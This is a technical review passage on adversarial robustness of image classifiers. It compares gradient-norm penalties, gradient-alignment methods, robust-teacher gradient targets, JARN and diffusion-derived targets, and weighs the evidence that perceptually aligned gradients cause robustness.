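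Adding the same function to every logit changes only the first term of the Jacobian and does not affect any decision. The second term contains exactly the gradient differences that appear in the linearised distance. A network cannot lower this penalty by becoming overconfident, since multiplying the logits by a large constant raises it. It can lower the penalty by dividing the logits by a constant, but that does not improve robustness either.

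Finlay and Oberman addressed that loophole in 2019. In their condition above, −ℓ is the gap between the correct class's output and the largest other output. If the gradient of ℓ is never longer than a constant Λ, no perturbation smaller than −ℓ(x)/Λ can change a correct decision. Dividing the outputs by ten divides both −ℓ and Λ by ten, so the guaranteed distance stays the same. Smaller gradients therefore help only if the gap does not shrink by the same factor. The bound was useless as a practical estimate against L-infinity attacks because it allowed an error rate of 100% at every distance, so Finlay and Oberman relied on the version with a local gradient and an allowance for curvature.

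They also replaced the second backward pass with a finite difference:

$$\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_2^2\approx\left(\frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

Here d is the unit vector along the gradient, which training treats as fixed, and h is a small step, 0.01 in the experiments. On CIFAR-10 networks, the approximation was roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation. Its error grows when the loss curves between x and x + hd, so minimising the right-hand side also discourages curvature, and the guarantee depends on that curvature being small.

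A CIFAR-10 network trained with the version of the penalty suited to L-infinity attacks misclassified 9% of clean images and 59% of images attacked at 8/255. Adversarial training gave error rates of 16% and 46%, and took 12 hours instead of 5. The attacks included a gradient-free method and two others known to get past masked gradients. On ImageNet, which was harder, even the strongest penalty left the true class outside the network's top five guesses for 53% of images attacked at 2/255 and 96% at 8/255. *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (2022) later combined a Jacobian penalty with one on input gradients, but according to Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, no penalty of this family had been competitive on ImageNet before 2024.

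### The norm penalty on ImageNet

The version that worked is also the simplest. To first order, an L-infinity attacker can raise the loss by ε times the L1 norm of its gradient:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big[L(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)\big]=L(x)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

If the loss were exactly linear within ε, adversarial training and an L1 penalty on the gradient would be the same thing. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues minimised

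$$0.8\,L(x,y)+1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_1$$

with ε = 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 adjusts for the way the network rescales pixel values. The training images were natural ones with the usual augmentations, never adversarial ones. The network was Swin-B, a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a grid of interacting patches. Training started from a pretrained network and ran for 100 epochs (passes through the training set). The table gives accuracy in per cent, with AutoAttack at three values of ε.

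| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Norm penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, 3 PGD steps | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.94 |

At ε = 4/255, the penalty reaches 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the computing time. The near-tie at smaller ε may overstate how well the penalty does, because the adversarially trained network was trained for 4/255 and might have done better at 1/255 if trained for that. Raising the weight of the penalty from 1.2 to 1.4 increased robust accuracy to 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. Under a 100-step PGD attack, the gap between the penalty and adversarial training stayed below ten points for every ε up to 32/255.

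Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the much worse results of earlier attempts to the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change in a network's weights can make its input gradient jump. When a penalty contains that gradient, the derivatives used in gradient descent don't reflect the jump. Transformers use smooth activations such as GeLU, a rounded version of the ReLU. To test the explanation, they took a pretrained ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, replaced its ReLUs with GeLUs or another smooth function called SiLU, and briefly retrained it to recover its accuracy. They then trained each version for 50 epochs with either method.

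| Activation | Norm penalty: clean | Norm penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GeLU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

The smooth activations raised robust accuracy by about 23 points with the penalty and by one or two with adversarial training. The ReLU network also failed on clean images, which suggests that the optimisation broke down, not that small gradients are of little use. Even smooth networks collapsed if the initial learning rate was too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes. Older negative results on ReLU networks are therefore poor evidence about how much robustness small gradients can give. The same caution applies to all methods that supervise gradients, since they all differentiate through the input gradient.

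A penalty on the loss gradient could easily encourage overconfidence and so mask gradients. Besides the AutoAttack result, several checks provide evidence against that here. Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success by 0.02 percentage points, and adding further attacks raised it by 0.08. The penalised network had 63.6% accuracy on images crafted with PGD against the adversarially trained network, but 54% when the same attack targeted it directly. If its gradients were masked, one would expect the direct attack to be less effective than the transferred one, because it would follow misleading gradients. Accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as ε grew.

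On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, the penalty reached 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 78% on clean images, while adversarial training reached 42.1% and 70%. However, that adversarial training baseline was weak. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, had reached 44.5% under AutoAttack and 81% on clean images with the same type of network, using a one-step form of adversarial training. The ImageNet comparison is more informative because its baseline was a recipe that was then the state of the art.

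A more recent method, from *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), trains a network to respond less along the input directions to which it responds most strongly. It finds these directions without computing gradients with respect to the pixels, and takes as much compute as 2.8 PGD steps. Here too, lowering sensitivity makes networks robust to small L2 perturbations without a perceptual target, and transferred attacks are again weaker than direct ones. Multi-step adversarial training is substantially better at large perturbation sizes.

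### Gradients, curvature and linearity beside adversarial training

The norm penalty and adversarial training lead to networks that are hard to tell apart at the images themselves. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the three Swin-B networks on ImageNet validation images:

| Mean over images | Ordinary | Norm penalty | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of the loss gradient | 28.7 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
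| Curvature of the loss | about 10⁶ | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Curvature relative to gradient norm | about 10⁴ | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Local linearity error | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Correlation of saliency with edges | −0.45 | +0.56 | +0.56 |

Curvature here is the fastest rate at which the loss gradient changes in any direction. The linearity error is the difference between the loss at a point between two randomly perturbed copies of an image and a straight-line estimate of that loss. Both measures vary so much between images that their standard deviations are often larger than their means, so only large differences deserve weight, and the observed differences are very large. Curvature fell by about six orders of magnitude, even though the penalty has no second-order term. This drop matters because small gradients at the images do not guarantee robustness if the gradients grow quickly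 nearby.

The remaining difference appears away from the clean images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured gradient norm and curvature along the straight line from clean images to their adversarial versions. Both started at similar values in the two robust networks, then rose faster in the penalised one, and the loss rose with them. They suggest that the penalised network may have overfitted to clean images, the only points where the penalty applies. Its average linearity error was more than twice as high as under adversarial training, which fits this account.

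### Alignment that nobody trained for

The last row of that table, the correlation between saliency maps and image edges, matters most for the causal question. The ordinary network was most sensitive in flat regions, and the two robust ones were most sensitive along edges. The average correlation was +0.5627 for both the norm penalty and adversarial training. With the loss gradient in place of the saliency map, the figures were +0.568 and +0.569. The gradients of the two robust networks also look alike, and both resemble the input image.

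The linear identities discussed above suggest why shortening a gradient would also turn it toward something meaningful. Take two images x and x′ of different classes, and let f be the difference between the two classes' logits. The change in f between the images equals their distance times the average, along the line joining them, of the gradient's length multiplied by its cosine with that line:

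$$f(x)-f(x')=\|x-x'\|\cdot\overline{\|g\|\cos\theta}$$

Suppose the classifier needs f to change by 10 over a distance of 20. The average on the right must then be 0.5. A gradient of length 50 needs a cosine of only 0.01, which looks like noise, while a gradient of length 1 needs a cosine of 0.5. The classification loss keeps the change in f from collapsing, so if the penalty shortens the gradient, the cosine has to rise. Differences between photographs of different things are probably largest around outlines, which would explain the edges. This deduction only approximates the experiment, where the penalty acted on the loss gradient at single images and not on f along whole lines. But its only assumption about human perception is that the classes differ in ways people can see.

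Adversarially robust networks have aligned gradients, and networks with aligned gradients are often robust. But penalizing gradient size alone increased both alignment and robustness, so the two would be expected to correlate across models even if alignment did not itself contribute to robustness. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence that alignment causes robustness than is commonly assumed.

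By the identity |f|/‖g‖ = D cos θ, if the score and the distance D to the boundary along a recognisable change stay fixed, shortening the gradient is the same as raising its cosine with that change. Neither can then cause the other, so it does not follow that size is the real cause and alignment a side effect. The two can change separately only when the linear approximation fails or when the target direction is unrelated to how the classes differ. A control with meaningless targets tests the last case, provided that its gradients have the same length relative to the score.

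The edge correlation has two other limitations. Because it uses absolute values, it measures where a network is sensitive, but not whether following the gradient would add features of another class. A higher correlation also does not necessarily mean greater robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align its gradients with edges, and it scored higher than either of the others, at +0.61, but had only 35% robust accuracy.

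A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that copying a visible property of robust gradients can fail to improve robustness. The adversarially trained network had many more near-zero derivatives than the penalised one, almost all of them in the green channel. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried to imitate this by doubling the penalty on green gradients. Robust accuracy fell from 51.66% to 51.38%, and clean accuracy also fell slightly.

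### Aligning neighbouring gradients with each other

The word "alignment" has another use in this literature, which is easy to confuse with perceptual alignment. *GradAlign*, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced, is a training term that compares the loss gradient at an image with the loss gradient at a randomly perturbed copy:

$$\Omega(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

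Each component of η is drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. The term is zero when the gradient keeps the same direction throughout the neighbourhood. It does not depend on the gradient's length or favour any particular direction.

It was meant to repair a faster form of adversarial training that uses one FGSM step per image instead of several PGD steps. One step finds the worst perturbation if the loss is linear within ε. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, one-step training worked until about epoch 23. Then, within a single epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The cosine between neighbouring gradients dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 at the same time. Training had curved the loss surface in a way that made the one-step attack fail. This is known as *catastrophic overfitting*, and it amounts to gradient masking that arises during training.

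The same collapse occurred in a network with one layer and four filters, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion could inspect. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

Adding GradAlign prevented the collapse. The table shows accuracy under a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts. The models in every row but the last were trained on one-step FGSM images. CURE is an earlier penalty on the squared change in the gradient between an image and its FGSM version.

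| Training on CIFAR-10 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM alone | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| FGSM and squared gradient norm | 46.69 | 13.64 |
| FGSM and CURE | 47.25 | 25.38 |
| FGSM and GradAlign | 47.58 | 28.88 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04 | 33.24 |

At 8/255, the norm penalty and CURE did almost as well as GradAlign. At 16/255, the norm penalty became unreliable, with a standard deviation of 11 points across five runs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute GradAlign's advantage to the fact that it does not depend on gradient length. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, one-step training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, and GradAlign did not improve on it. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did see a collapse at 4/255 when they trained Swin-B for 100 epochs with a randomised FGSM step, but they saw none with their norm penalty.

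The two-dimensional examples show that the two kinds of alignment differ. The fragile score x₁ + 10x₂ has the same badly aligned gradient everywhere, so its GradAlign penalty is zero. The score x₁(1 − 100x₂²) has a perfectly aligned gradient at the data points, but at (1, 0.05) its gradient is (0.75, −10), which has a cosine of only 0.07 with the gradient at (1, 0). GradAlign would penalise this change heavily, while a term that supervises the gradient only at data points would not penalise it at all. The two kinds of alignment are also independent in real networks. A ResNet-18 with random starting weights, which has learned nothing about images, already has a cosine of 0.85 between neighbouring gradients.

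The two properties are complementary because neither alone is much evidence of robustness. A gradient can be well directed at an input but change direction within ε of it, or stay constant but point along noise. GradAlign's results cannot show what either property achieves without adversarial training, because the networks were trained on adversarial images throughout.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, took up the measurement and dropped the penalty. Their *PertAlign* is the cosine between the loss gradient at a randomly shifted image and the loss gradient after the attack step δ from there. One-step adversarial training computes both gradients anyway, the first to make the attack and the second when it updates the weights, so the measure costs almost nothing. GradAlign, by contrast, slowed FGSM training about threefold. For a step of size α in a direction v, they show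 that

$$1-\mathrm{PertAlign}\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hv)_{\perp g}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

where g is the gradient, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and the subscript keeps only the part of Hv at right angles to g. PertAlign therefore falls when the gradient turns quickly relative to its own length, much like the relative curvature that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured.

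The same approximation applies to GradAlign if random noise replaces the attack step. Teymourian and colleagues explain that PertAlign usually gives a lower value than GradAlign because loss surfaces curve most along adversarial directions. They say the gap disappears during catastrophic overfitting because the surface then curves in nearly every direction. In one FGSM run, both measures began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

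They also argue that GradAlign constrains a network in directions no attacker would use and so reduces clean accuracy. The reduction was modest in the original experiments, where GradAlign reached 81.0% on clean CIFAR-10 images and ten-step adversarial training reached 81.9%. SORA, their training method, shortens the attack step when a related measure indicates that the loss surface is curving, and it keeps the loss function unchanged. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while two earlier one-step methods stayed below 2%.

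## Gradient targets copied from robust models

Penalizing gradient size produces robustness without any perceptual target. To show that alignment itself helps, an experiment has to change the gradients' direction and produce more robustness than their size would explain. The first attempts date from 2019, when the obvious source of meaningful gradients was a network that was already robust.

### Interpretation Regularization

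Noack, Ahern, Dou and Li released *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* in 2019 and published a revised version in 2020. Their method, *Interpretation Regularization*, minimises

$$L(x,y)-\lambda_d\cos\big(\nabla_x z_y(x),\,I(x)\big)+\lambda_m\,\|\nabla_x z_y(x)\|_2$$

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class and I(x) is a target picture for the image x. The cosine term turns the logit gradient toward the target, and the norm term shortens the gradient.

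The targets came from a teacher network adversarially trained with L2 perturbations. To clean up the teacher's gradients, Noack and colleagues used SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients computed on many noisy copies of the image (here 50). They then set every value within one standard deviation of the mean to zero, leaving only the strongest parts. The resulting MNIST targets are easy to interpret. The target for a handwritten 3, for example, has negative values where extra strokes would turn it into a 6.

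The experiment also included three controls. Some students learned from the gradients of an ordinary, non-robust teacher. Others learned from the robust teacher's targets with the pixels randomly permuted, which keeps every value but scrambles the image. A third group had no targets and used only Jacobian regularization, which penalizes the gradients of all the logits. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent for the weaker of two robust teachers, trained with an L2 bound of 80/255. The attack was PGD with 40 steps.

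| Training | Clean | L2, 80/255 | L-infinity, 4/255 | L-infinity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00 | 11.84 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Jacobian regularization alone | 85.41 | 58.96 | 32.27 | 2.51 |
| Non-robust teacher, raw gradients | 81.43 | 45.04 | 16.69 | 0.40 |
| Non-robust teacher, SmoothGrad | 84.39 | 53.84 | 28.00 | 1.84 |
| Robust teacher, SmoothGrad, permuted | 85.70 | 58.20 | 29.19 | 1.87 |
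| Robust teacher, raw gradients | 85.39 | 62.45 | 39.93 | 8.20 |
| Robust teacher, SmoothGrad | 85.69 | 63.71 | 46.64 | 14.25 |
| The robust teacher itself | 90.34 | 75.14 | 59.43 | 25.37 |

At 8/255, the student trained on intact SmoothGrad targets reached 14.25% robust accuracy, a little over half of its teacher's 25.37%. Permuted targets gave 1.87% and Jacobian regularization gave 2.51%. Clean accuracy was almost the same in all three cases, so the extra robustness did not come from a greater loss of clean accuracy.

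The target's visual content mattered less against weaker attacks. At 4/255, permuted targets produced 62% of intact targets' improvement over ordinary training, compared with only 13% at 8/255. Much of the protection against small perturbations therefore seems to come from the norm term and from regularization in general.

A stronger norm penalty also narrows the gap. A second comparison used a teacher trained at 320/255 and students with about 79% clean accuracy. Jacobian regularization reached 11.23% robust accuracy at 8/255, and SmoothGrad targets reached 18.78%. This comparison had no permuted control.

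Two design choices limit what the main comparison can show. Noack and colleagues chose the weights λ_d and λ_m by a search with the robust teacher's raw gradients as targets, then reused them for every other kind of target. The permuted and non-robust targets might have done somewhat better with weights tuned for them. The tables also omit the cosine term alone, so they do not show how much robustness comes from matching gradient direction without a norm penalty.

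The loss also has a theoretical weakness. It supervises only one logit, so a network could satisfy it by adding the same function to every logit, which would change no decision. The students did become more robust, so training must have done more than this. A possible reason is that, in most of the networks, the correct class's logit had a much larger measured gradient norm than the others. The difference between its gradient and another logit's, which determines the nearby decision boundary, was then mostly the gradient that the loss supervised.

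### Permuting the targets by degrees

In the most informative experiment, run on MNIST, Noack and colleagues permuted between 10% and 100% of the pixels in each SmoothGrad target, in ten steps, and trained three networks at each step. They kept the loss weights fixed, and permutation does not change the mean or spread of a target's values.

Robust accuracy fell as the permuted share rose. In the main MNIST comparison, accuracy at an L-infinity bound of 0.2 was 66.9% with intact targets and 54.4% with fully permuted ones. The cosine between gradients and targets also fell, because the networks could not match the permuted targets. The gradients also became shorter.

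The networks trained on the most scrambled targets had the shortest gradients but were the least robust, so short gradients can't be the whole explanation. Jacobian regularization also produced shorter gradients than Interpretation Regularization on both datasets, yet it gave less robustness than the robust teacher's targets under every attack. Among the early experiments, the scrambling series is the best evidence that gradient direction matters as well as size, because only the targets changed and the result was the opposite of what size alone would predict.

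However, the linearised distance to the boundary depends on the length of the gradient relative to the difference between scores, and the plots show only the length. If permutation reduced the score differences faster than it shortened the gradients, gradient size could still explain the loss of robustness. Clean accuracy fell slightly over the series, from 98.1% to 97.4%, so the scrambled targets interfered somewhat with classification.

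Bad targets may also cause some of the decline. At the same bound of 0.2, Jacobian regularization alone, which uses no target, reached 60.6%, roughly halfway between the results for intact and fully permuted targets. A network trained to match its gradients to noise therefore did worse than one trained without a target.

Besides removing the targets' meaning, permutation also removes the resemblance between neighbouring pixels and any rule connecting an image to its target, so a network has little to learn. A sharper control would use targets that are smooth and learnable but wrong, such as one borrowed from a digit of another class. Without such a control, the series supports the claim that direction matters but can't show that it matters because it is meaningful to people.

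### The distillation objection

In *knowledge distillation*, a student network learns to imitate a teacher. Interpretation Regularization may work the same way, by passing on the teacher's robustness rather than by making gradients meaningful. Because the robustness would then come from a model that already had it, Ganz and colleagues later excluded robust models as a source of target gradients.

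Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) found in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* that ordinary distillation, which copies only the teacher's outputs, lost most of the teacher's robustness. They added a term to the training objective for the distance between the student's and teacher's loss gradients on clean images. On CIFAR-10, this raised a student's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 5.97% to 17.81%. On ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 1.5% to 37.5%, and AutoAttack showed a similar trend to PGD.

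They also proved a bound that helps to explain the effect. For any perturbation η within a radius δ, the losses of student s and teacher t satisfy

$$\big|L_s(x+\eta)-L_t(x+\eta)\big|\le\gamma_s+\gamma_t+L_s(x)+L_t(x)+\delta\,\|\nabla L_s(x)-\nabla L_t(x)\|$$

where γ measures how far each network's loss departs from a straight line within that radius. If both networks classify the clean image confidently and are nearly linear around it, a student with matching gradients must respond to attacks much as its teacher does. No term in the bound depends on what the gradients look like. A robust teacher with gradients that looked like static would serve equally well, if one existed.

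Robustness can transfer even through a signal that is not an image. In *MixACM* (2021), the student matches its teacher's *activated channel maps* on natural images. Despite the name, such a map contains one number for each channel of a layer and has no spatial layout. By 2023, gradient matching was explicitly a distillation technique. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) reports that bringing a student's gradients closer to its teacher's coincided with higher robustness.

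Noack and colleagues anticipated the objection that the student only inherits its teacher's robustness. They reply that smoothed targets worked better than raw ones from the same teacher, and that smoothing should not help if the student were only inheriting robustness. On CIFAR-10 with the weaker teacher, smoothing raised accuracy at 8/255 from 8.20% to 14.25%. On MNIST, students with smoothed targets even outperformed their teacher under some L-infinity attacks, which the teacher had not been trained against.

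The reply is weaker than it looks, because smoothing the gradients may amount to choosing a more robust teacher. Averaging a network's gradients over random noise e gives exactly the gradient of the averaged network:

$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[\nabla_x z_y(x+e)\big]=\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_e\big[z_y(x+e)\big]$$

The right-hand side is a form of randomized smoothing, a method for making classifiers robust, applied to logits. Apart from the removal of small values, SmoothGrad targets are therefore the raw gradients of a different, smoothed teacher. The published results don't show how robust the smoothed teacher was, so the improvement could come from better gradient images or from a more robust teacher.

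The benefit of smoothing also varied. With the stronger CIFAR-10 teacher, raw targets gave slightly higher accuracy than smoothed ones under L2 attacks (63.7% versus 62.6% at the smaller bound). A student can also outperform its teacher without meaningful targets. On MNIST at a bound of 0.30, the teacher had 5.5% accuracy and the student 11.5%, but a student with fully permuted targets also beat the teacher, at 7.6%. The results at 0.25 are stronger evidence that meaningful targets help, because only students with the robust teacher's intact targets exceeded the teacher's 32.1%, reaching 37.9% with raw gradients and 41.2% with smoothed ones.

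The non-robust teacher is a further test because it had almost no robustness to pass on. Smoothing its gradients raised the student's accuracy at 4/255 from 16.7% to 28.0%, which favours the reply, but permuted targets gave 29.2%. On MNIST, the non-robust teacher's smoothed targets beat permuted ones under four of the five attacks, but by less than three points, and they did worse than Jacobian regularization under all five. Only a robust teacher's targets had a large advantage over permuted ones. This could be because the student inherited the teacher's robustness or because only robust teachers have sufficiently meaningful gradients, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

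### Transfer between different tasks

Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, extended the same idea to teachers from other tasks. They started with a network robust on one dataset, retrained only its last layer on another, and used its loss gradients as targets for a new student. The student was trained on natural images with two extra loss terms. One penalised the squared distance between the student's and teacher's gradients at each image. The other came from a *discriminator*, a separate network trained to distinguish student gradients from teacher gradients while the student was trained to make them indistinguishable.

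Some of the CIFAR-10 results came close to those of adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent at 8/255 for different numbers of PGD steps. The first three rows show students that differ in the teacher's original dataset or in how the images were enlarged to fit the teacher.

| Training | Clean | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet teacher, simple resizing | 88.7 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 45.1 | 43.0 |
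| Tiny-ImageNet teacher, learned resizing | 93.2 | 58.8 | 44.5 | 32.4 | 18.7 |
| MNIST teacher | 93.6 | 63.6 | 56.9 | 43.5 | not given |
| Adversarial training | 87.3 | 55.5 | 47.3 | 45.9 | 45.3 |

The student in the first row loses little robust accuracy as the attack gets longer. Its robust accuracy is nearly twice that of a Tiny-ImageNet network with a retrained last layer, which reached 22.5% at 100 steps. Inherited robustness alone does not obviously explain so large an improvement, although the student could learn better features for CIFAR-10 than a frozen teacher could provide.

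The MNIST result is harder to believe. A robust MNIST network with its last layer retrained on CIFAR-10 classified 33.4% of clean images correctly but only 0.12% under attack, so the teacher had almost no robustness on this task to transfer. Chan, Tay and Ong suggest that such a teacher's predictions may stay the same under attack even when they are wrong, but this drop means that the attack changed almost all of its correct predictions. The student's accuracy fell another 13 points between 10 and 20 attack steps, while the adversarially trained network's had almost levelled off. A longer attack would probably have reduced this student's 43.5% considerably, as it did for the student with learned resizing.

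An ablation on CIFAR-100 bears on the distillation objection. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 16.0% with the discriminator alone, 3.9% with only the term that matches individual gradients, and 21.7% with both. Making the gradients generally resemble a robust network's thus helped more than copying each one. But the discriminator also constrained the network much more heavily, since clean accuracy was 58.9% with the discriminator alone and 78.4% with the matching term alone. The comparison is therefore not a fair test of whether the gradients' appearance matters more than inherited boundaries.

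### Real images as the standard

A discriminator can also be used without a robust teacher model. In *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) trained one to distinguish training images from a classifier's loss gradients, after a small extra layer had adjusted the gradients to the range of pixel values. The classifier learned to fool the discriminator, and its gradients came to visibly resemble the images. The training used neither adversarial examples nor a robust model, so the objection that robustness was distilled from a teacher does not apply.

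The method, known as JARN, adds random noise to the training images, so the relevant baseline is training with noise alone. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, JARN reached 15.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 7.5% for noise alone and 45.9% for adversarial training. A penalty on gradient size gave 0%, although later work achieved much higher accuracy with such penalties.

The theoretical case for JARN was weak. It relied on an inequality from Etmann and colleagues in which alignment with the image is part of an *upper* bound on robustness, and raising an upper bound need not raise robustness itself. The discriminator also checks only whether a gradient looks like some real image, so a classifier could in principle pass with a truck-like gradient for a picture of a frog.

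A stronger attack later removed nearly all of the apparent robustness. Croce and Hein measured 0.26% accuracy under AutoAttack for a network with 93.8% clean accuracy. Their improved version of PGD, with 100 steps and the ordinary cross-entropy loss, reduced accuracy to 2.1% by itself. Croce and Hein (2020) note in the list of defences accompanying their *AutoAttack* code that they retrained the network themselves. Its clean accuracy was almost identical to the original's, so a large difference between the two networks seems unlikely.

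In the original results, JARN's accuracy fell from 50.0% after 5 PGD steps to 27.6% after 10 and 15.5% after 20, with no sign of levelling off, suggesting that longer attacks might lower it further. Chan and colleagues argued that the network did not rely on gradient masking, because it resisted transferred adversarial images better than it resisted direct attacks. This shows only that the direct attacks were more effective than the transferred ones, and direct attacks can still stop too early. Square Attack would not have exposed the problem either, since it left accuracy at 71%.

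JARN is therefore an early example of a model with image-like gradients but almost no robustness at the standard bound. This is evidence against image-like gradients being sufficient for robustness. It is weaker evidence about perceptual alignment in the stricter, generative sense, because the discriminator does not test whether a gradient shows features of the right class.

It also weakens confidence in the other results from that period. Neither Interpretation Regularization nor input-gradient transfer appears in Croce and Hein's list, and the original evaluations of both relied on PGD. Noack and colleagues also averaged accuracy over three restarts of the attack. The stricter practice is to count an image as misclassified if any restart succeeds, which can only lower the score, so their 14.25% is best read as an upper estimate. JARN lost 15 points to AutoAttack, which is more than the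 12-point advantage over permuted targets. Still, the norm term discourages the inflated logits that often cause gradient masking, and the models trained on intact and permuted targets were tested with the same attack, so the finding that intact targets do better is more secure than the size of the gap.

### Targets from the nearest example of another class

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues used an alignment term that rewards a gradient for pointing toward the closest example of the nearest wrong class. The term takes no targets from a robust classifier and does not penalize gradient size.

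The closest example is hard to find because a dataset rarely contains it. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the target was the difference between each training image and the closest picture found by searching the inputs of an image generator that produces pictures of a requested class. In a test on small artificial images of squares, for which the right direction was known, the estimate had an average cosine similarity of 0.66 with that direction. On CIFAR-10, the generated pictures usually resembled the requested class, but the search failed more often for some classes, such as airplanes, and for images with white backgrounds.

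On CIFAR-10, robustness improved less against L-infinity attacks than against L2 attacks, where it roughly doubled. PGD needed an L-infinity bound of about 1.5/255 to make the model misclassify half the test images, compared with 1.0/255 for ordinary training and 2.9/255 for adversarial training. All three values are far below the standard 8/255, and a test at that bound would make this method look like a failure. Clean accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.1%.

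The term also improved robustness in detecting chronic lung disease from chest X-rays. It raised the tolerable L2 perturbation from 0.73 to 2.91, compared with 4.97 for adversarial training. All three networks were only 64% to 66% accurate on clean X-rays, and robustness from adversarial training varied widely between runs.

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues also trained networks adversarially at several strengths and compared alignment with robustness across them. The correlation was 0.996 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on MNIST, but only 0.28 on the X-rays. The strength of adversarial training could affect both alignment and robustness, so even the CIFAR-10 correlation does not show that one causes the other.

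## Gradient targets from class images and diffusion models

A student network that learns from a robust teacher's gradients may inherit the teacher's robustness. Ganz and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their targets from class images and a diffusion model. Their networks kept much of their accuracy under AutoAttack without training on any attacked images. This result is the main evidence that training for perceptually aligned gradients makes a classifier robust. But using one arbitrary image per class as the target gave 84% as much robust accuracy against L2 attacks as the best targets did, so much of the effect may have little to do with perception.

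### The loss

The training objective was

$$L(x,y)=L_{CE}(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{C}L_{\cos}\big(\nabla_x z_j(x),\,g(x,j)\big)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second compares the gradient of each class's logit z_j with a target g(x, j), a picture of the change that should make image x look more like class j. Each CIFAR-10 image has ten targets, including one for its own class. The cosine loss depends only on the gradient's direction, and λ sets the weight of that loss. For CIFAR-100, Ganz and colleagues drew ten of the 100 classes at random in each training step to save computing time.

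In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, a 2022 workshop version of the study, Ganz, Kawar and Elad explain why they ruled out robust classifiers as a source of target gradients. Training on labels makes the student's outputs agree with the robust classifier's at each image, and training on its gradients makes the gradients agree too. The student then copies the robust classifier to first order, so its robustness would not show that perceptually aligned gradients were the cause. They still trained such students to set an upper limit on what the loss could achieve.

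### Targets that point at a class picture

The simple targets all have the form

$$g(x,j)=r_j-x$$

where r_j is a picture that represents class j. The target is the straight line from the current image to that picture. In the *one image* version, r_j is an arbitrary training picture of class j, the same for every x. In the *class mean* version, it is the average of all training pictures of the class, which one can multiply by a constant to give it the norm of a real image. In the *nearest neighbour* version, r_j depends on x. It is the closest picture to x, by L2 distance between pixels, in a small sample from class j.

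Each of these targets is one picture subtracted from another, so it looks like a double exposure. Ganz and colleagues had doubts about them from the start, because a single image is a biased representative of its class, and pictures of the same class vary so much that their average may show nothing recognisable.

### Score-based gradients

The more elaborate targets come from a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can generate new ones by starting from pure noise. Given an image x_t with noise level t, the model estimates the *score*, ∇ log p(x_t), the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable. If the model also receives a class label y, it estimates the score for that class, ∇ log p(x_t | y).

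Bayes' rule connects these scores to classification:

$$p(y\mid x_t)=\frac{p(x_t\mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x_t)}$$

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to the pixels removes p(y), which does not depend on the image, and leaves

$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x_t)=\nabla\log p(x_t\mid y)-\nabla\log p(x_t)$$

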